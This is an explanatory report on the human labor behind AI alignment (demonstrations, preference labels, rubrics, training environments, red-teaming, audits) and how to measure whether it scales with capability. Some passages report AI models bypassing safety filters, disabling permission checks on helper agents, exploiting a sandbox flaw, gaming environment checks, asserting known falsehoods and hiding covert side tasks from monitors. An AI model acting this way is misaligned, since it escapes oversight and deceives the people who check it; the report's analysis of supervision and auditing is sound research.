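# The Human Labor Behind AI Alignment and Whether It Scales with Capability

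## The human work that goes into aligning a model

AI alignment is the effort to make AI models act as the people who build and use them intend. For the chatbots and agents that companies sell today, much of that effort is human work. People write examples of good answers, compare a model's answers, draw up criteria for grading them, try to provoke the model into misbehaving, and read the records of what it did. In this report, supervision labor means the paid human hours spent producing, checking or attacking a model's behavior in order to align it.

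Models are quickly becoming more capable, and the human labor needed to align them may grow even faster. If each stronger model needs disproportionately more human supervision to behave as well as the last one did, present success may not last. Developers would eventually run short of people qualified to judge the model's work, or of money to pay them. If the labor stays flat while capability climbs and behavior holds up, this worry goes away. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the people involved do, because the work consists of several different jobs that need not grow at the same rate.

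### From text predictor to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that developers of the leading models do not publish full details of their training. The best model to follow is therefore an old one, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step of its training and reports how much data was used. Developers have since added steps, but those early ones remain the foundation.

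Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web. People gather and filter the text, but nobody grades the model's behavior. The result is a base model, which continues text even when someone wants an answer. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base, answered in two sentences and stopped.

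Post-training is everything that turns the first kind of model into the second, and most supervision labor starts there. Making a model larger does not replace post-training. OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the job through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were the answers the model should have given to various prompts. At first they also had to write many of the prompts, since customers rarely typed instructions into GPT-3 at the time. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate the demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

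Writing good answers takes people a long time, and models have become good at it. By the time of Llama 3.1, in 2024, the best models were more reliable than people on all but niche topics, according to *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. People still write prompts, as well as answers to the hardest tasks.

Comparing answers is easier than writing them. A preference label is a person's judgment of which of two or more model answers is better. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The top-ranked answer only had to be better than the others shown, so it could still be bad. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, which is reasonable for a subjective judgment but leaves a lot of noise in the labels.

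### How preference labels become a reward

The next stage needs a grade for every answer the model tries out, far more grades than people could give. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a person's place. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Nobody tells it what the number should be. Its only task is to predict, from the difference between two scores, which answer the labeler chose:

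probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 50 percent. If A is one point ahead, the chance is 73 percent, and at two points it is 88. Only the gap between the scores affects the prediction. After the reward model makes a prediction for a pair, training adjusts its internal numbers so that the score of the answer the person chose rises relative to the score of the other. After enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has ever read. In one experiment, OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on about 72 percent of the time and those of other labelers about 70 percent of the time, roughly as well as one labeler predicts another.

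Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the model. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. It also penalized the model for diverging too far from the version trained on demonstrations. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a model trained too heavily to maximize its scores will produce bad answers that score well.

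In RLHF, people label a limited number of comparisons, and a reward model trained on them can then grade as many attempts as the developer can afford to run. But the comparisons become outdated, because labelers judged the model's answers from before training, and the trained model writes different ones. The remedy Ouyang and colleagues describe is to collect new comparisons on the current best model, train a new reward model and repeat the process. According to Lambert, Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 such stages. Some of this labor therefore has to be repeated for every new model, however good the previous reward model was.

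### Principles, rubrics and training environments

A preference label records which answer a person liked but not why. Developers now also write down their reasons. Anthropic does this in a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values it wants its model Claude to have. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), post-training aimed to make the model behave in line with that document. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, people write principles and a model uses them to criticize answers and choose between them, so one written sentence can apply to any number of comparisons.

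A rubric does something similar for a single prompt or type of task. It is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure ancient artifacts for an exhibit. The rubric has ten items, including hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, and looser principles about clarity and style.

Rubrics matter because many tasks have no answer that software can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them as the training reward in medicine and science, and compared this with the usual shortcut, in which a model grades each answer directly on a rating scale. Their best version did up to 31 percent better, in relative terms, on the medical test HealthBench and 7 percent better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench itself grades with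 rubrics, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is probably the fairer measure. Models often draft the rubrics, but in some of the work that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys, experts wrote them, and the method worked on models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters.

People build training environments for agents, which are models that carry out tasks instead of just answering. An environment is a simulated task, with an automatic or rubric-based score, where a model learns by trial and error. It might consist of a mock company's email and files, a request from a manager, and a program that checks whether the job got done. People have to invent the task, build the mock company and write the program. This work has become a large business. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, Surge AI, which supplies human data to most of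 the leading labs, marketed environments as its biggest product in August 2026.

An environment can be used for thousands of attempts, so a careless design can do harm thousands of times. A model that finds a flaw in the check gets the reward without doing the work. Anthropic's review of the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 therefore looked for cheating and lying inside the environments, a job that exists only because of the earlier work of building them.

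### Attacks and transcripts

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail so that developers can fix the failures. At Surge, contractors try to get an agent to break its safety rules and then suggest repairs. Volunteers also attack models in public prompt injection competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in an email or web page that an agent will read. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from the entries that worked across several models, made them into a reusable test, and ran it on Claude Fable 5.1 before the model's release. The same attacks can test every later model, but they become outdated as models and attack methods change, much as preference labels do, so Gray Swan keeps holding new competitions.

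The last job before release is the alignment audit, a systematic search for unwanted behavior in the finished model. The search covers transcripts, which record what the model did and sometimes its reasoning, and models now do much of it. Anthropic ran an automated audit and also monitored the model's use inside the company. The monitoring found that the model worked around safety filters or launched helper agents with permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. Reading transcripts at random would be unlikely to uncover such rare cases. Interpreting the findings still takes judgment. During outside testing, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was working in, to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but another reviewer might have rated it higher.

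### Three kinds of labor in one figure

A published figure for "human data" or "alignment effort" can mix three things that behave very differently as models improve.

Contractors produce demonstrations, labels, rubrics and attacks on the model one example at a time. Their hours grow in proportion to the number of examples, unless someone finds a way to make each hour more productive.

Research staff write the labeling instructions, manage the vendors and design the training. They also look for ways to reduce the contractor time needed, as OpenAI did with its rankings. Having labelers rank up to nine answers at once yields as many as 36 pairs per prompt, but the pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model at first fit them too closely and did worse on new pairs. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, a one-time change to the training code that anybody could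 use on later models for free.

Poor preparation by staff can also waste contractor hours, so a count of hours can overstate how much useful alignment work was done. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that Hugging Face, an AI company where he then worked, received its first purchase of preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. The team was not ready to use the data, so its test results barely changed while the labelers kept working until the contract ended.

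The remaining kind of labor raises capability. An expert who writes out the solution to a physics problem makes the model better at physics, while a reviewer who marks down an answer for hiding uncertainty makes it more honest. Only the reviewer's hours are supervision labor, though both people may work for the same vendor and appear on the same invoice. Most of the work falls between these two clear cases.

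Each InstructGPT labeler gave a single ranking that had to cover whether an answer followed the instruction, made things up or could do harm. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. On tasks where the answer should rest only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. That improvement could be called honesty or better reading, so the labelers' hours can't be divided between the two.

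Coding agents raise the same difficulty. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. It may have become more honest about failure, or it may have failed less often and so had fewer occasions to lie. But on a measure where skill helps little, it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to do so and the harm seemed low. A contractor who builds a coding environment with a check that catches fake completions trains both honesty and skill. The measured trend in supervision labor therefore depends on whether the contractor's hours count as alignment work or capability work.

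Developers' own disclosures do little to settle this. In the "Crowd workers" section of the September 2026 card, Anthropic says it engages people through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe conditions. It does not give the number of workers, hours, labels or attacks. It also does not mention rubrics or environments in that section, although it has been a client of Surge, which sells both, since 2022.

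Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a section on crowd workers. It also listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" as a source of training data, in a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The matching passage in the 2026 card omits that phrase and refers to public and private datasets and to synthetic data from other models. The 2026 card still mentions crowd workers on the next page, and "private datasets" could easily include paid work, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic stopped using contractors. In 2022 OpenAI reported how many contractors it had hired and how many prompts went into each step, whereas Anthropic's 2026 card, for a far more capable model, names the tasks but not the amounts.

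## How to measure supervision effort against capability

Published hours would not be enough to show whether supervision is keeping up with the models. A developer that doubles its labor to align a slightly better model is in worse shape than one that doubles it to align a model that can do ten times as much. What matters is how fast labor grows relative to capability, and economists have a standard tool for such comparisons, the elasticity. Supervision elasticity is the percentage rise in supervision labor per one percent rise in capability, with measured alignment held fixed. Between an older model (1) and a newer one (2) it is

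supervision elasticity = ln(H2 / H1) / ln(C2 / C1)

where H stands for human hours, C for capability and ln for the natural logarithm. The logarithms make steps of different sizes comparable, so that two doublings in a row count for exactly twice as much as one.

If the elasticity is 1, hours grow in proportion to capability. If it is 2, doubling capability quadruples the hours. If it is 0.5, doubling capability multiplies the hours by about 1.4, and if it is 0, each model generation takes the same number of hours as the last. People worry about elasticities above 1, where each further unit of capability takes more supervision than the one before.

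The condition about alignment is essential because any developer can lower the number by supervising less and accepting a worse-behaved model. Both models have to reach the same score on the same test, which in practice is usually an alignment audit. These audits also have flaws.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer spends 100,000 hours of supervision labor on one model and 300,000 on the next, and the two are equally well aligned. Average pay rises from $30 to $90 an hour because judging the newer model's work requires specialists. The older model can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the newer one can do eight-hour tasks.

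Hours tripled while capability rose eightfold, so the elasticity of hours is ln 3 / ln 8, or 0.53. The wage bill rose ninefold, from $3 million to $27 million, so its elasticity is ln 9 / ln 8, or 1.06. Supervision effort therefore grew proportionally more slowly than capability in hours, but slightly faster in dollars. The hours figure is relevant to whether enough people exist to do the work, and the dollar figure to whether the developer can afford them.

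If the developer instead measures capability with an index that moves from 130 to 150, measured capability rises by only 15 percent and the elasticity in hours increases to 7.7.

| | Capability as task length (1 to 8 hours) | Capability as an index (130 to 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Labor in hours (100,000 to 300,000) | 0.53 | 7.7 |
| Labor in dollars ($3 million to $27 million) | 1.06 | 15.4 |

The elasticity of 7.7 depends on where the index happens to start, even when the models and the hours stay the same. If the index's designers had subtracted 100 from every score, the models would have moved from 30 to 50 and the elasticity would be 2.2. If they had added 100, it would be 13.2.

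### Time horizon

An elasticity only makes sense on a ratio scale, which has a real zero, so that "twice as much" means something. Money and hours are measured on ratio scales, but temperature in Celsius is not, because 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10 and the ratio between the two temperatures is different in Fahrenheit.

Task length passes this test. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon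 is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, which is usually much less. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

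Measured against time horizon, an elasticity of 1 has a concrete meaning: supervision hours grow in step with the length of the tasks the model can do. The choice of success rate hardly affects the result. The baseline equation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(task length)

Each AI model has its own a, but all share the same b. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent therefore shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, which cancels in C2 / C1.

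A measurement error that affects all models equally also cancels out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

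An error confined to the longer tasks would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If it did, their times would be too short, and the newer model's true horizon would be longer than eight hours. If the true horizon were 2.3 times as long, the elasticity in the invented example would fall from 0.53 to 0.38. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing another error, a modeling mistake, had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier models. Cutting only the newer model's horizon by 20 percent would raise the elasticity in the example from 0.53 to 0.59.

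A more basic problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks barely get harder for the models between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A developer that tripled its supervision hours at each step would have an elasticity of 0.48 both times, even though the second step was a far bigger improvement in capability. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so any comparison that starts with it crosses this flat range and probably understates how much labor supervision took relative to the capability gained.

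METR is running out of suitable tasks at the top of the range. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and stronger models have come out since. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Human labor is also one of the limits. When METR (2026) released its current set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. Nguyen and Fithian give about four attempts per task as typical. At that rate, timing people on all 31 would take at least about 1,000 hours.

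### Indexes without a real zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works better when progress is fast, because it combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one number. Its publisher, the research organization Epoch AI, set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, the two numbers used in the invented example. Epoch AI describes absolute scores as meaningless by themselves, but differences between scores are meaningful because, in theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

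The right figure to report with such an index is the percentage growth in hours per point. Tripling the hours over 20 points comes to 5.6 percent per point, regardless of where the scale starts. Points also convert roughly into task length. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 20 points would mean four doublings, or 16 times the task length, and the elasticity would be 0.40 instead of 7.7. That relationship may have changed since the launch.

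Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, uses internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In September 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98, compared with 160.73 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.46 for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 is about 2.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, but its 95 percent range runs from 158.20 to 169.00, so the true gain could easily be zero. An elasticity divides by that gain, so it needs models whose scores are far apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, could be the starting point because it anchors the scale at 130, about 32 points below Mythos 5.1. Both scores have to come from the same edition of the index, because Anthropic recalculates all scores whenever it adds models.

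### Capability at which tasks?

METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and picks ones that a program can score. These tasks need the least human judgment to supervise. If capability grows faster on them than on other tasks, dividing supervision effort by METR's measure of capability understates the effort needed per unit of capability in domains where people do most of the checking.

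The gap between tests and ordinary work can be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google had measured on work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so it would not cancel the way a constant shared factor does. If the invented developer's newer model could do real work tasks only three times as long as the older model could, instead of eight times, the elasticity in hours would be exactly 1. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, although the two models in the title top the ECI.

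The elasticity also doesn't account for how fast capability grows over time, so a value below 1 can still require a fast-growing workforce. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, an elasticity of 0.53 means 88 percent more supervision hours every year. If the horizon doubled in half the time, hours would have to grow 3.5-fold a year at the same elasticity. A speed-up of this size is realistic. METR studied Anthropic's progress with special access to the company and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

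### Observed and required labor

Observed labor is the labor developers used, and required labor is the minimum that would have achieved the same alignment. The worry about running out of qualified people concerns required labor, but invoices and headcounts measure only observed labor.

Because budgets rise with revenue, a company whose sales have tripled can triple its labeling contracts without checking whether its models need the extra work. Some of that money will be wasted, as it was when Hugging Face's labelers kept working on data the team was not ready to use. Suppose the invented developer needed all of its first 100,000 hours but only half of the later 300,000. Required labor then rose from 100,000 to 150,000 hours, which gives an elasticity of 0.19, about a third of the observed figure.

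Alignment standards also change. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It also gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 broader biological safeguards than its weaker models, although it judged that neither had reached the next danger threshold in its policy. The hours spent on such precautions partly reflect the company's greater caution, and an older model would also have needed more hours under the same standard.

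Whether the extra work of meeting stricter standards should count is debatable. A model that can help with dangerous biology does more damage when it misbehaves than one that can only write poor essays. If each failure becomes ten times as harmful, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of ten to keep expected harm constant. Someone who cares mainly about harm would therefore raise the standard along with capability, and would consider an elasticity measured at a fixed failure rate too low. Someone asking whether models are getting harder to align would keep the failure rate fixed. Both questions are sensible, but they have different answers, so researchers who publish an elasticity should state which one it addresses.

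Observed labor can also fall short of what a fixed standard requires. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The condition that alignment stays fixed therefore fails with either predecessor, since alignment declined slightly from Opus 5 and improved from Mythos 5.

Models are also being used in new domains. InstructGPT's labelers judged written answers, whereas Anthropic now tests resistance to prompt injection separately in coding, computer use and web browsing. Total supervision hours can rise as domains are added, even if supervising each existing domain takes fewer hours than before.

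### Domains, labels and hours per label

To see where growth comes from, it helps to split contractor hours into three factors:

H = domains × labels per domain × hours per label

A "label" here is any single piece of work, such as a comparison, a rubric, an attack or the review of a transcript. Suppose the invented developer covered 10 domains with 20,000 labels each, at half an hour per label, for a total of 100,000 hours. For the newer model it covered 20 domains with 10,000 labels each, at an hour and a half per label, for a total of 300,000 hours. The elasticities are 0.33 for domains, −0.33 for labels per domain and 0.53 for hours per label. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, they add up to the same total elasticity as before, 0.53. The increase comes from the extra time per label, since the other two changes offset each other.

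The number of domains that need their own labels depends on how well good behavior carries over from one domain to another. If a model that learned to admit uncertainty in medicine also does so in law, the developer can skip most of the legal labels. If it doesn't, the developer needs a new group of experts to label data for each new domain.

The number of labels per domain can fall as models learn more from each label, but it can also rise steeply when the remaining failures are rare. A reviewer has to read about 300 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs in 1 output in 100, and about 30,000 outputs for a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000. Software can reduce this reading by choosing which outputs people check. When METR measures a time horizon, for example, it collects about 1,000 runs, uses language models and keyword searches to flag many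 of the suspected cheats, and then has several people check the flagged runs.

Hours per label depend on the length of the work under review. If checking a task takes a tenth of the time it takes to do it, a reviewer needs 6 minutes for a one-hour task and 48 minutes for an eight-hour one. Hours per label then have an elasticity of 1 with respect to task length, and the elasticity of total hours can stay below 1 only if the developer cuts the number of labels. Automatic checks could remove this dependence on task length, but they miss some problems. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole than when it relied on an algorithm.

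This product doesn't include research staff's time. The hours they spend writing guidelines or fixing the training code need not grow with the number of labels.

### What a developer would have to publish

For each model, outsiders would need the number of hours the developer paid for, by job and by domain, along with the number of labels and the average pay. Staff hours should be listed separately from contractor hours. Work that trains both behavior and skill, such as building coding environments, needs its own line so that readers can calculate the elasticity with and without it.

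The developer would also have to state how much older data it reused. If the hypothetical developer reused all of its first model's labels to train the second, the second model depends on 400,000 hours of work rather than 300,000, and the elasticity is 0.67. The developer would need to report both models' scores, with error ranges, on the same capability measure and the same alignment test.

Developers will object that publishing supervision hours helps their competitors. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding evidence from METR's review of its progress. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removal and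 whether its findings depended on the removed material. Supervision hours are easier to share safely because the formula uses only their ratio. If a newer model took three times as many hours as an older one, the developer could report 100 for the older model and 300 for the newer one, and let an outside auditor confirm the underlying records.

### Varying the hours while holding the model fixed

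Even complete disclosure would only reveal observed labor. Measuring required labor takes an experiment that holds the result fixed and compares the human hours needed to reach it. METR has already tried a suitable design on a different problem. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to do the same task, making a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

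To apply this to supervision, a developer would make four copies of one pretrained model and train them the same way, but with 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 hours of human work. It would then give each copy an alignment test that nobody involved in the training had seen. Plotting scores against hours would show how many hours it takes to reach a chosen standard. The developer would repeat this with a newer model. If the older model, with a one-hour horizon, reached the standard at 100,000 hours and the newer one, with an eight-hour horizon, at 150,000, the required elasticity would be 0.19, regardless of what the developer had actually spent. Existing experiments that vary the amount of training data come close to this, but they count labels, which misses any change in how long each label takes.

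The experiment would take 375,000 hours of labor per model if each of the four copies had separate data. Drawing the smaller sets at random from the largest would reduce that to 200,000 hours, but only if people label everything in one go. When they label in rounds, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 2, each round depends on a model trained on data from the earlier rounds, so the developer can't draw the smaller sets afterward.

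Researchers need to track labelers' tools as carefully as their hours. If the people supervising the newer model have a better AI assistant, a low elasticity may be due to the assistant rather than an easier job. Running the experiment once with each generation's own tools and once with the same tools throughout would separate the two effects. Researchers also need to measure the copies' capability again after training, since the labels may have made some of them more skilled as well as better behaved.

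The alignment test is the hardest part to control. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a newer model's faults are harder to detect, it will seem to reach the standard after fewer hours of supervision, and the measured elasticity will be too low.

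## How many demonstrations and preference labels each generation used

When developers describe the human work behind a model, they usually count labels rather than hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published such counts for their early chat models, and these remain the best record of how supervision labor changed between generations. The counts rose from tens of thousands of ranked prompts in 2022 to 1.4 million comparisons in 2023, and Meta reported more than 10 million human-annotated examples in April 2024. Most other developers had stopped publishing counts by then, and Meta soon stopped too.

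The table's figures up to 2024 come mainly from developers' papers and model cards, the short descriptions they release with a model. For later models, *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the documentation of six model families for ten kinds of information, including the amount of human preference data.

| Model | Year | Demonstrations by people | Preference data from people | Share produced by models |
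|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | about 13,000 prompts | about 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 answers ranked for each | not published |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 2022 | not published | 166,353 comparisons | not published |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons | not published |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | part of "over 10M" examples | part of "over 10M" examples | not published |
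| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 items | over 98 percent |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | not published | percentages by subject only | "most"; over 25 million examples |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2023–2025 | not published | not published | not published |
| Claude 2 to Claude 4 | 2023–2025 | not published | not published | not published |
| Gemini 1 to 2.5 | 2023–2025 | not published | not published | not published |
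| Llama 4 | 2025 | not published | not published | not published |

### Rankings, pairs and borrowed labels

The InstructGPT and Llama 2 rows count different things, so comparing them directly exaggerates the growth in preference data. InstructGPT's labelers ranked sets of answers, each yielding 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,000 rankings reported by Ouyang and colleagues amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. Meta's labelers chose between two answers at a time. Meta therefore used 43 times as much preference data as OpenAI when measured in labeling tasks, but between 1.2 and 7 times as much when measured in pairs. Chalkidis puts the early projects at 50,000 to 200,000 pairs, and the low end of that range seems to count each of OpenAI's rankings as a single pair. None of these figures measures labeling time, since ranking nine answers takes far longer than choosing between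 two.

The number of workers would help readers estimate the labor involved, but few developers report it. Chalkidis gives a range of 30 to 40 workers for the early projects that reported a number, and Meta gave none for Llama 2.

Anthropic made its 2022 preference comparisons public, and Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) lists 122,387 of them for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two. The same hours therefore produced both preference labels and red-teaming, and a developer that reported the two jobs separately would have to decide where to count those hours.

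Meta then reused Anthropic's labels to train Llama 2's reward models. Its own labelers made just under half of the 2.9 million comparisons it lists. More than a third were unpaid votes by users of the question site StackExchange, and most of the rest came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because developers reuse each other's labels, adding up all their training data would count some paid hours twice.

The number of demonstrations never grew the way the number of comparisons did. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations after its staff compared the human answers in 180 examples with answers from the model they had just trained. The model's answers were often as good, so Meta shifted its effort to collecting comparisons. It had also left out millions of ready-made demonstrations from other sources because a smaller set from its own vendors gave better results.

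### Llama 2's weekly loop

Meta had two reasons to want so many comparisons. More data kept making the reward models more accurate, with no plateau by the end of the project. And each improvement in the chat model made the existing comparisons less relevant, so Meta collected new ones every week in a loop:

1. A labeler writes a prompt and receives two answers, each from a different version of the model. The labeler picks one and marks it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covers "unsure"). Separate instructions apply to helpfulness and to safety, and the safety instructions ask for prompts designed to provoke bad answers.
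2. Meta sets aside 1,000 comparisons from the new batch as a test. It adds the rest to the earlier batches and trains two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.
3. The chat model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward models score them, and Meta trains the chat model to imitate the best one. After the fourth version, Meta added a stage of reinforcement learning.
4. The improved model goes back to the labelers alongside its predecessor. Their next comparisons supply training data and also show whether the new version is really better.

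Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons and trained five successive versions of the model this way. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, about 45 times as many. The last seven batches supplied 80 percent of the total.

The paper doesn't report labeling hours, but assuming roughly five minutes per comparison, the whole project would have taken about 118,000 hours. The first batch would have required 12 people working a 40-hour week, and the last about 520. The actual increase in staff was probably smaller, because Meta attributes the growing batches partly to labelers becoming faster with practice.

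This growth happened within a single model generation, on top of the same pretrained model. It also reflects how much data Meta chose to buy. A team that sees its reward model improve with every batch of comparisons has good reason to order a bigger batch, whether or not the chat model would have been acceptable with less data. Meta may have needed far fewer than the 1.4 million comparisons it collected.

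### How labels lose value

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Suppose an early version of a chat model often ignores part of the question. Labelers prefer complete answers, so the reward model learns to score completeness highly. Once training has fixed the fault, both answers in a comparison are complete, and one might be better because it gets a date right. The reward model was trained on few comparisons that depended on dates, so its scores don't reliably identify the better answer. Worse, it may still give higher scores to answers that cover more, which will train the chat model to pad its answers.

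Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without comparisons on the latest model, and cites an earlier study for the effect.

New labels also become less informative as the model improves. Over the 14 batches, labelers marked a sharply rising share of comparisons "negligibly better" or "unsure" because they were increasingly choosing between two good answers. Such choices are close to random. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the labeler's choice 81 percent of the time when the labeler rated one answer significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time for the closest pairs.

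These less informative labels probably took longer to make. The average answer grew from 159 tokens (words or parts of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last, so labelers had over 60 percent more text to read for each comparison. Meta also asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta made the prompts more complex after each round to target areas where the model lagged. Answers were 21 percent longer on average than in the Llama 2 data, and labelers now also improved some of the winning answers, either by editing them or by telling the model what to change. Meta then discarded every comparison in which the preferred answer was only slightly or marginally better, so a count of labels in the training data would understate how many comparisons labelers made. If half of all comparisons are near-ties, a developer with this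 rule pays for two comparisons to get one it can use.

Old preference labels keep some of their value. Meta mixed Anthropic's and OpenAI's datasets into Llama 2's training even though other models had written the answers in them. It saw no harm and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had relied little on new labels from updated models. Most of the comparisons were of answers from models trained only on demonstrations, and only some were of answers from models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

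For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all usable comparisons collected so far. It also trained the chat model directly on these comparisons, mainly the latest batches, so that the examples resembled what the current model would write. This second step used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other without using a reward model's score. Older comparisons were still useful for teaching the reward model what people like, but much less useful for correcting the current model's mistakes.

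The amount of new labeling each generation needs therefore depends on the training method. A developer that uses a reward model can keep its existing labels and buy new ones mainly for answers that differ from those already labeled, while a developer that trains directly on comparisons has to replace more of them each time.

### From ten million human examples to no count

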